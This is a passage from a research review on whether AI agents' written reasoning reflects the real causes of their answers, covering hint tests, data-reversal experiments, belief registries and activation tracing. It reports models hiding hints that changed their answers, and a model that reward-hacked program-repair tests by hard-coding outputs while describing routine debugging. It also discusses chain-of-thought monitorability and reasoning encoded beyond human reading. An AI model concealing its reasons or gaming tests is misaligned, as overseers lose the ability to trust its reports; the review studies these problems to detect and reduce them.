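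2. It drew arrows between them, such as from a hypothesis to a test of it, from evidence to the judgement it informed, or from one hypothesis to a revised one. Each arrow needed a supporting quotation.

The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns. In 68% of traces, agents ignored evidence, meaning that no later step used a result they had obtained. Agents revised a hypothesis after finding evidence against it in 26% of traces. They stated a hypothesis but never tested it in 53%, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in only 7%. The table gives the rates for each model.

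| Share of traces with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested hypothesis | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The appendix's prose discussion of these results gives quite different numbers, such as 88% for ignored evidence in both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The table is more believable because its averages are close to the overall rates.

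In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. The model wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then submitted that molecule as its final answer on the grounds that simulations can be wrong.

The 68% figure probably overstates the problem. A trace counts if even one result goes unused, so an agent that runs more tests has more chances to leave one unused. This may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and used tools heavily, has the highest rate. The rate was also higher on procedural tasks (82%) than on hypothesis-driven ones (60%), although procedural tasks require less weighing of evidence. The labelling model was also instructed to omit any link it was unsure of, and each omission can make a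 result look ignored. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels, but they seem to have checked only the labels and links the model had produced, which would not reveal any it missed.

The 26% is also hard to interpret, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Unresolved contradictions are a better measure because they include only cases where the agent met evidence against its hypothesis and neither revised it nor proposed another. They appeared in about a quarter of the traces from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, which is much less than 68% but still high for a system meant to do science. Agents failed in a similar way on Gogleva and colleagues' simulated organisms, where they often had the deciding result and still named the wrong fault.

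Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds, the software that prompts a model and runs its tools, cannot fix these failures. In their statistical model of task success, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5%. They also started some agents partway through an earlier successful run, but on hypothesis-driven tasks this helped only when the agents started near the end of that run. However, the researchers compared only two simple scaffolds, neither of which required an agent to record its beliefs, so their conclusion may not hold for more demanding designs.

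### Changing the data to see whether the answer changes

An agent might base a conclusion on a result without recording the connection in its trace. It can also describe a careful analysis but take its answer from memory. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) avoid both problems by changing the data and running the agent again.

Their main test uses 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell. One question asks which of four genes was used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li compute the answer that the data support by taking each gene's average activity in endothelial cells and subtracting its average in all other cells. They then make three new versions of the data and recompute this statistic to confirm that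 each edit worked:

- In the neutral version, they shuffle the cells and genes and rename the samples. PECAM1 is still the right answer.
- In the withdrawn version, they delete PECAM1, so the data no longer settle the question.
- In the reversed version, they swap the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7. The data now support PAX7.

After PECAM1 was deleted, Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". This answer would get full marks on a benchmark that compares answers with a fixed key.

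"Evidence-grounded accuracy" is the share of runs that meet three conditions. The agent must answer correctly on the original data, change its answer or say that the data are insufficient when the evidence is deleted, and switch to the new answer when the evidence is reversed. On the PECAM1 question, all 16 runs were correct on the original data, but only five switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed. Three of those five also met the deletion condition, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3/16, or 19%. The table covers all 18 questions.

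| Model | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The three Claude models averaged 95% accuracy with the data and 83% without it, but their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. Chance doesn't explain the gap, because neutral edits changed answers no more often than rerunning the agent did. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after evidence was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li counted only explicit statements that evidence was missing, every agent's score fell to between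 17% and 28%.

Reading a single trace cannot replace this test. Any trace and answer produced on the original data could have come from an agent that would have answered differently if the data had been different, or from one that would have given the same answer regardless. Someone who sees only the trace cannot tell which agent produced it. Whether the answer depends on the data is a what-if question in Woodward's sense, and answering it requires an intervention.

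Language models that grade other models' work can favor conclusions that match the answer key over conclusions that follow from the evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each graded condensed traces using the original answer key. When the evidence was reversed, both usually gave a higher score to an agent that ignored the reversal than to one that followed the new evidence. Telling the graders that matching the key was not enough mostly corrected this.

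The 41% figure should not be read as the share of sound answers. Keeping the old answer could sometimes be reasonable, since a biologist who saw PAX7 expressed in endothelial cells might suspect swapped labels. But most runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, and agents followed biologically ordinary reversals, such as a shift in cell proportions, only 67% of the time. The forced choice also affected the results. When Claude agents could say that the data were insufficient, the credit they received after a withdrawal fell by more than half, while their accuracy on intact data did not change. The wording of the PECAM1 question, which is about which gene "was used", is another weakness. Deleting the gene from a file doesn't change what the original scientists did, so an agent that remembers their choice has arguably answered the question.

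Hiding the gene names reduces this problem considerably. On ten of the questions, Zhang and Li replaced each gene name with a meaningless code in both the data and the text. Across the Claude models, accuracy without the data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance, while accuracy with the data barely changed. With the names hidden, agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So the agents could analyse the data, but when they could see the gene names, they often favoured what they already knew over their analysis. This is less worrying when the prior knowledge is right, but such an agent will tend to miss results that contradict established knowledge, which are often the interesting ones.

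The method's main limitation is that it requires questions that a simple statistic can answer. Only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions qualified, and the researchers dropped four of those because the data did not support the official answer. In an open-ended project, nobody can say in advance what the right conclusion from altered data would be.

### A record of each change of belief

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) instead has the agent keep a record that others can inspect. Its Hypothesis Evolution Protocol enters each hypothesis in a registry with P(H), the probability that the agent currently assigns to it. The agent can change P(H) only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. The software lets it mark a hypothesis as supported only if P(H) is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if P(H) is at most 0.2. A hypothesis that the agent can't test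 further becomes dormant, with a stated reason. The registry keeps every entry, so the agent can't drop a failed hypothesis without leaving a record.

They tested it mainly with GPT-5.5, on questions about which crystal structures a machine-learned model of atomic forces favours, and why. In one run, the agent gave a plausible electronic mechanism a belief of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after testing. It proposed a refined version at 0.58, which fell to 0.18, and then looked for the explanation in another part of the crystal. A reader can follow this history, rerun the tests and judge whether each change was reasonable. For example, the agent's belief in another hypothesis fell from 0.35 to 0.16 after one piece of evidence. By Bayes' rule, the odds fell from 0.35/0.65 to 0.16/0.84, so the agent treated that evidence as about 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true.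 An expert can dispute that number, but has little to dispute when the agent writes only that a result "casts doubt" on an idea.

The comparison with an ordinary planning agent is limited because only the agent with the protocol had a tool for recording beliefs. The planning agent spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while the agent with the protocol usually followed evidence with an update. The experiment shows that GPT-5.5 will use the registry, but not whether doing so improves its conclusions. The agent's final rules correctly predicted the preferred structures of compounds it had not yet examined, which supports its conclusions. However, Takahara and Mizoguchi note that these rules describe the force model's behaviour, which may differ from that of real materials.

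The registry also does not establish that the evidence caused the change of belief. The agent supplies the probabilities, and it could settle on a conclusion first and choose numbers to fit. Zhang and Li's proof applies here too, because an agent that responds to evidence and one that does not could leave identical registries. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported, which raises this suspicion. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high priors only to good hypotheses, or may not have tested the hypotheses it rated highly severely enough. Replaying a run with one result reversed, to see whether the belief falls where it previously rose, would help to decide between these explanations.

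Agents' logs are also usually too long for people to review, as Lotz and Wenzel point out. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) use other agents as auditors to trace claims back through saved code, data and reports. When the researchers planted errors in the claims, the auditor found them with an F1 score of 96.5%. The proportion of people's findings that matched planted errors was nine times as high when they had access to an auditor as when they had only the paper and code. An auditor also caught a real error, in which a model had used test data during its development, and the researchers went back to an earlier checkpoint and reran the work. Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, but this is good evidence that detailed records help people find mistakes in the research. The records are much weaker evidence of why the model reached its conclusion, because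 the reasons in them are still text that the model wrote.

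## Do written reasoning steps report what caused the answer?

A model's written reasoning often helps produce its answer, but it can leave out something that changed the answer. Researchers test for both by altering the prompt or the reasoning text, rerunning the model and comparing the answers. Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions or arithmetic, but the same issue arises in scientific research. For example, a biologist who reads an agent's trace wants to know whether the agent chose PECAM1 for the reasons it lists or because of something else.

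### Two paths from prompt to answer

A language model reads the prompt, writes a chain of thought, and then produces an answer with access to both. The prompt can therefore affect the answer directly or through the chain of thought. Someone who reads only the chain of thought can't tell how much of the prompt's influence was direct.

A hint test checks whether C mentions a cause that the researchers planted in P. It usually has four steps:

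1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a different answer, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. Apart from chance variation between runs, the hint must have caused the switch.
4. Count how many of those cases mention the hint in the reasoning.

Suppose a model answers 400 questions and switches to the hinted answer on 100 of them. If its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 25 of those 100 cases, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 300 questions, so it doesn't measure how often hints change a model's answers. A model that switched only four times and mentioned the hint in one of those cases would also score 25%.

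In a text intervention, researchers keep the prompt the same and change the model's written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake, paraphrase it or replace it with dots, then let the model answer. If the answer changes, it depended on the written reasoning.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose someone gives a model the hospital table from earlier and adds that a professor thinks the drug works. The model compares patients of equal severity and answers yes. Without the professor's remark, it would have compared the overall recovery rates and answered no. If researchers replace its argument with a comparison of the overall rates, the answer changes to no, so the answer depends on the written argument. That argument is also right about the drug, but it omits the professor's remark, which is the reason the model compared patients of equal severity.

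Conversely, a model might write "the professor says yes" and still give the same answer after researchers delete everything it wrote.

### What the hint tests found

Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, described in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They rearranged the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose that position when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead argued in detail for the wrong answers.

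In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues published a study in which they truncated, paraphrased or added mistakes to the written reasoning of Claude models. How much the models' answers depended on that reasoning varied substantially from task to task.

If deleting a reasoning step leaves the answer unchanged, the result is hard to interpret. In an example from Barez and colleagues, someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, and the model still answers 12. They conclude that the model was not relying on that step. But the model may have used the step when it was present and recalled the answer when it was missing. The blicket machine has the same problem when both objects are on it and either is enough to light it, because removing one leaves the light on. Barez and colleagues themselves cite evidence that networks contain such backup routes.

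By 2025, developers were training models specifically to write long reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes how Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these models with six types of hint. Some were innocuous, while others presented the answer as something the model had gained unauthorised access to. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it appeared to rely on it, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a trace is complete.

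Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. In some traces, a model made an error and later continued as if it hadn't. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other sides and gets the right perimeter. The written steps would lead to a different answer, so the 13 must have come from something outside them. On hard competition problems, models also made invalid leaps in logic and still reached the correct solution. These cases are more natural than planted hints, but researchers can find them only where a model makes visible mistakes.

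### "Lie to Me" and the trouble with counting mentions

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest of these hint tests, gave twelve models with public weights 498 exam-style questions, each with six types of hint towards a wrong answer. The five types that add text to the prompt changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two methods to decide whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second counted any phrase such as "professor believes" as an acknowledgement and sent cases without a match to a panel of three other models. The table shows seven of the twelve models.

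| Model | Acknowledged the hint, phrase search and panel | Acknowledged the hint, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All twelve models | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The models' relative rankings differ between the two methods, although Young describes them as stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of twelve with the Claude judge and first with the phrase search, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think falls from third to ninth.

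Young's results for different types of hint also depend on the method. With the Claude judge, models acknowledged social pressure least often, at 35.5% for hints about their own supposed earlier answer and 53.9% for hints from a professor, compared with 79.4% for hints from a stolen answer key. With the other method, the professor hint had the highest rate, at 97.3%. Models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time but often presented the answer as the result of their own reasoning. That counts as faithful if mentioning the hint is enough, but a reader who wants to know what caused the answer needs the model to acknowledge the hint's influence.

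The wording of the hints may affect the results as much as the judging does. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's study and 39% in Chen's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A figure such as 25% therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so rates from different studies are not comparable.

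Users who see only the final answer, or a company's summary of the reasoning trace, would also miss most of the models' acknowledgements of the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords, the twelve models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young calls this suppression, which seems too strong, because a final answer normally leaves out most of what is in the trace.

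In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, Meek and colleagues (2025) found that the hint didn't change the answer in 67–76% of cases, and that many models failed to mention the hint in those cases. They treat this omission as hidden unfaithfulness. That is a harsh standard, because a hint that made no difference to the answer isn't one of its causes, and an explanation can reasonably leave it out.

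Hint tests also stop working if models stop following hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem" and note that Anthropic wrote in its model card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. The problem is not universal, since the models Young tested switched to the hinted answer in 20% to 45% of hinted runs on average, depending on the model. But the method is least informative for models that rarely follow hints, and these may include the ones that scientists most want to use.

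### Reasoning that matters and still omits the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran both kinds of test on the same cases. For three small models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. Replacing the reasoning in those cases with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and as many as 60% for Llama 3.2 3B. For two larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, the figure reached 72% with one type of hint and was close to zero with another. All of these traces would count as unfaithful in a hint test, although many of them affected the answer.

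To measure how much of a hint's influence passes through the text, Zaman and Srivastava used causal mediation analysis, a method that Pearl helped to develop. Write p(P, C) for the probability that the model gives the hinted answer after prompt P and reasoning C. Let P′ be the prompt with the hint and C′ the reasoning that the model writes after reading it. Then

direct effect = p(P′, C) − p(P, C)
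indirect effect = p(P, C′) − p(P, C)

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with the original prompt and reasoning. Adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises this to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. Removing the hint but keeping the reasoning it led to gives 60%, so the indirect effect is 50 points. Most of the hint's influence then passes through the written reasoning, even if the word "professor" never appears in it.

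The professor hint had an indirect effect above zero in the three small models on every task. A hint that stated the answer in a metadata tag worked mostly by the direct path, while a subtler hint that marked an option with black squares worked mostly through the reasoning. This difference is expected, since a model can copy a stated answer without reasoning.

The language model that checked the reasoning for mentions of the hint was inaccurate. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found 31% of the real ones. Some of the "silent" cases may therefore have mentioned the hint. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the text interventions on traces that contained no hint words, their conclusions held.

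Zaman and Srivastava argue that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, because a short text has to leave things out. As evidence, they generated many responses to each hinted question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. With 16 responses and the professor hint, that chance was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B. This is weak support, because a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its responses would mention it at least once in 16 about 89% of the time, and a user usually reads only one response. For the other two types of hint, the chance barely rose with batch size. Zaman and Srivastava take this as support for their view, but the chance would also stay low if the model almost never mentioned those hints.

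Zaman and Srivastava are right that a model's written reasoning can still affect its answer when it doesn't mention a hint. But this does little to help someone checking for bias. If a professor's opinion determined which argument the model wrote, the argument does affect the answer, yet the reader still doesn't learn about the professor.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought should not be taken as a report of what caused the answer, at least without further checks. They consider it faithful only if the reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it, and it discloses everything relevant that caused the answer. The chains of thought in Turpin's and Chen's studies fail the disclosure requirement, and those with silent corrections fail the soundness requirement.

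Barez and colleagues require faithful reasoning to be sound, but whether reasoning is sound and whether it reports what caused the answer should be kept separate. A model that openly rejected the hospital's drug because of the overall recovery rates would be faithful despite its bad reasoning, yet by their standard it would count as unfaithful. Their case doesn't need this requirement, because in the hint results the models failed to disclose what influenced their answers, whether or not their written reasoning was sound.

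They also argue that such failures are to be expected because a network processes information along many routes at once, whereas text presents one step after another. To find √144, a model might recall the answer, carry out a procedure and match the problem to similar ones, all in parallel. A single narrative can describe at most one of these. Some evidence from activations supports this account.

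This argument proves less than the hint tests do. An explanation doesn't have to describe every route, and Barez and colleagues don't require it to match the computation one-to-one. On Woodward's account, a factor matters if changing it would change the answer. If three routes all lead to 12, an explanation can leave out two of them without misleading readers about when the answer would have been different, but it does mislead them if it leaves out a hint that switched the answer.

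This matters in practice because people already treat chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42. They also consider a defence of the practice. A model might reach a diagnosis by copying similar cases from its training data and then justify it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the justification, which may be correct and easy to read. But it doesn't help the doctor predict which patients the model will misdiagnose, because its errors depend on the cases it copied.

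METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a different reply in August 2025. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) is about whether the text contains enough information to monitor a model in practice, which requires less than a full account of every decision. METR suggests treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that a model uses for tasks that need memory or planning. Its researchers gave models clues to questions that were infeasible without them. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report*, when a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to detect its use.

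The causal graph shows why METR's result and Chen's can both be right. A hint such as "the answer is B" is easy to copy, so it can affect the answer directly. A clue that takes many steps to work out has to affect the answer through the text if the network can't do all the steps before it starts writing. This holds only as long as the model needs the text, so a task that forces one model to write out its reasoning may not force a stronger one to. The text also has to remain readable for people to see the clue's influence. Young cites work in which language models encoded reasoning in their text in a form that people could not interpret.

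For scientific work, this suggests that a trace is a better guide to a long derivation than to a recalled fact. The agents in Zhang and Li's experiment could name PECAM1 from memory, without their written analysis. An agent that fits an unfamiliar equation to new data is much less able to reach an answer without using its text and tool outputs.

### Can an explanation predict the next answer?

Mayne and colleagues ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. This is close to Woodward's what-if test. If a model explains a heart disease diagnosis by citing the patient's age, a reader should be able to predict its diagnosis for a similar but younger patient.

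They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no decisions from seven data sets about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For most of the data sets, they paired each case with a real one that differed in at most two features. Five other language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, once with its explanation of the first and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

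gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30%. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, with gains from 11% to 37%. The average gain was smallest on the moral dilemmas, at 6%, and largest on diabetes diagnosis, at 43%.

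An explanation could help predictors because it is sensible, rather than because the model knows its own reasons. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models of other families that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 points for the other families. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which is evidence of some self-knowledge. But another model's explanation still produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what helped the predictors was information about how a competent model would approach the case.

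Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It explained that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, so this plausible principle can't have decided both answers. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

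Some of the errors come from randomness, because nobody can fully predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. For Qwen3 32B, always predicting the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, compared with 36% using its explanations. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

This test doesn't measure whether the text produced the answer. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. An explanation that comes after the answer can't have caused it, but it can still describe the model's criteria well enough to predict other answers. This also held for reasoning traces. The results apply to settings where the model has no obvious incentive to hide anything. Mayne and colleagues also note that an average over many cases may not be enough where safety is critical.

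### Does training make reasoning more faithful?

Models trained to reason at length mention hints more often than ordinary models do. In a study by James Chua and Owain Evans that Barez and colleagues cite, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. Meek and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 43.8 percentage points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a hint about unethically obtained information. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method, because the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

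Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tried to find out which kind of training matters. They treated the instructions, the reasoning and the answer as variables in an SCM. They tested the arrow from reasoning to answer by replacing the reasoning with random reasoning. They tested the direct arrow from instructions to answer by keeping the reasoning fixed and suggesting a wrong answer, w, with a phrase such as "I think the answer is w". They drew an arrow if accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in its test. For reasoning models, they tested the long trace and the shorter visible steps separately, and counted an effect of either as an effect of reasoning.

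The two tests give four possible structures. The table shows how often each appeared across the models and tasks.

| Structure | Random reasoning lowers accuracy | Wrong suggestion lowers accuracy | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (the ideal) | Yes | No | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | No | No | 27% | 3% |

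GPT-4's causal structure varied by task. On three-digit multiplication, random reasoning cut its accuracy from 82% to 4%, while the wrong suggestion did not lower it, so Fu and colleagues classified the structure as a causal chain. On nine-digit addition, random reasoning made almost no difference, but the suggestion cut accuracy from almost 100% to 83%, so they classified the structure as a common cause. The drop in multiplication may overstate how much GPT-4 used its own steps, because a model that simply copied a number from the text before the answer would also lose accuracy when that text was random.

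Fu and colleagues credit the improvement to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The clearest comparison is among three models of the same size and family. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had the ideal structure on three of six tasks, and so did a version trained by distillation, in which it learned to imitate reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B, which relied almost entirely on reinforcement learning, had the ideal structure on five. When the researchers themselves applied reinforcement learning to the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the number of tasks on which it had the ideal structure rose from one to four.

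In that last experiment, replacing the reasoning had slightly less effect after training than before, at 58.7% of the maximum possible drop compared with 61.2%. The improvement came from resisting wrong suggestions, whose average effect fell from 7.5% to 5.5%. On the logic task LogiQA, the effect fell from 3.1% to 1.9%, which made it statistically insignificant and turned a "full connection" into an ideal chain. On addition, it rose from 7% to 20%. The training therefore mostly taught the model to ignore wrong suggestions on some tasks, which is useful but doesn't show that the model would mention a suggestion when it did follow one.

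Young reports that Chen and colleagues found reinforcement learning on final answers made Claude mention hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training rewarded models for exploiting a hint, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, reproduced this problem in a simple setting. They trained Gemma 3 1B on arithmetic questions that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, and its reasoning seldom mentioned the guess. The model earned the same reward whether or not it disclosed the shortcut. This fits with Fu's results. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to ignore suggestions that don't help it earn rewards and to use helpful ones without mentioning them.

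Jia and colleagues define three properties that faithful reasoning should have, using the same graph:

- Sufficiency means that the reasoning is enough to determine the answer. In symbols, the entropy H(A | C), the uncertainty about A that remains after reading C, is low.
- Completeness means that the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the reasoning is known, so that the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero. A silent hint violates this.
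- Necessity means that changing the reasoning would change the answer.

Completeness and necessity can be estimated from gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each token's internal representation would affect the answer. If prompt tokens account for a large share of the total, the model probably relies on a direct shortcut, while a large share for reasoning tokens suggests that it uses its reasoning. The main advantage of this approach is that no one has to plant a hint or guess the shortcut in advance.

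Jia and colleagues' validation was limited to comparing two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The entropy and gradient measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but another measure of necessity, based on hiding the reasoning from the model, wrongly ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher.

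They then changed how reinforcement learning updates the model in four ways, without changing the rewards. The update mask hides the prompt from the answer tokens while the program calculates the update. The gradient mask, a gentler version, leaves the calculation as it is but stops the update from strengthening the direct link from prompt to answer. CoT Gradient lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to weight changes. FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt so that shortcuts based on it become less reliable.

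In the arithmetic experiment, all four methods made the model include the professor's number in its reasoning much more often. Counting these mentions is a lenient test, because a trace that ends in that number contains it whether or not the model credits the professor. The researchers therefore also altered the number, either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the number in the prompt. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the number in the reasoning affected the answer at least about as much as the number in the prompt.

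A second experiment trained Gemma 3 4B to repair faulty programs, rewarding it when they passed a set of visible tests. Under every method, the model learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. Its programs passed almost all the visible tests but only about a third of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, its reasoning described routine debugging and almost never mentioned the table. With CoT Gradient, the update mask or FACT, the model often wrote the table in its reasoning first. The gradient mask did not help. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 gave similar results.

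These methods make cheating easier to see without making it less common. Jia and colleagues found the same when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints and then tested it with wrong ones. CoT Gradient left the model's accuracy unchanged, and the model followed the hints about as often as after ordinary training, but its reasoning reflected them more reliably. Nobody has yet reported whether the methods work on much larger models or on long research tasks.

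The methods also can't guarantee that the influence comes from the words themselves. A model has access to the whole prompt when it writes each reasoning token, and the activations it computes remain available when it produces the answer. The update mask prevents the model from using the prompt directly when it answers, but it can still use those activations. A hint could therefore affect the answer through the activations without appearing in the text, and someone with only the transcript couldn't detect it.

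## What do internal activations reveal about written reasoning?

A model's activations sometimes show that it reached an answer by a different method from the one it describes, or that its answer was predictable long before its written reasoning got there. Activations are the numbers from which a model computes every token it writes, so they contain much that a transcript leaves out. Researchers can record all of these numbers and even edit them, but they are hard to interpret. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) points out, the numbers aren't an explanation by themselves.

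### Adding by one method and describing another

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and finds two calculations running in parallel. One estimates the sum at roughly 92 by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other uses only the last digits and works like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

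When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This explanation is easy to follow and correct as arithmetic, but the traced computation has no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text and learns to do arithmetic by a separate process, so the two need not match. Because Claude gave this explanation after its answer, the example isn't direct evidence about reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

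Single neurons are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. The researchers got around this in five steps:

1. They trained a second network to reproduce the activations of Claude's neurons using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 9.
2. They ran a prompt through this replacement model. Wherever it differed from Claude, they added a correction, and they copied Claude's own pattern for moving information between tokens.
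3. They drew an "attribution graph", with features as nodes and their effects on one another as arrows, and removed the parts that contributed little to the output.
4. They grouped features with similar meanings by hand.
5. They suppressed or swapped groups of features in Claude itself and checked whether its output changed as the graph predicted.

The last step is needed because the graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from Claude. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph leads from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, Claude answered "Sacramento", so its answer must depend on an internal step that represents the state. Other researchers found a very similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B, according to *ADAG* (2026), which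 tries to automate the grouping and labelling.

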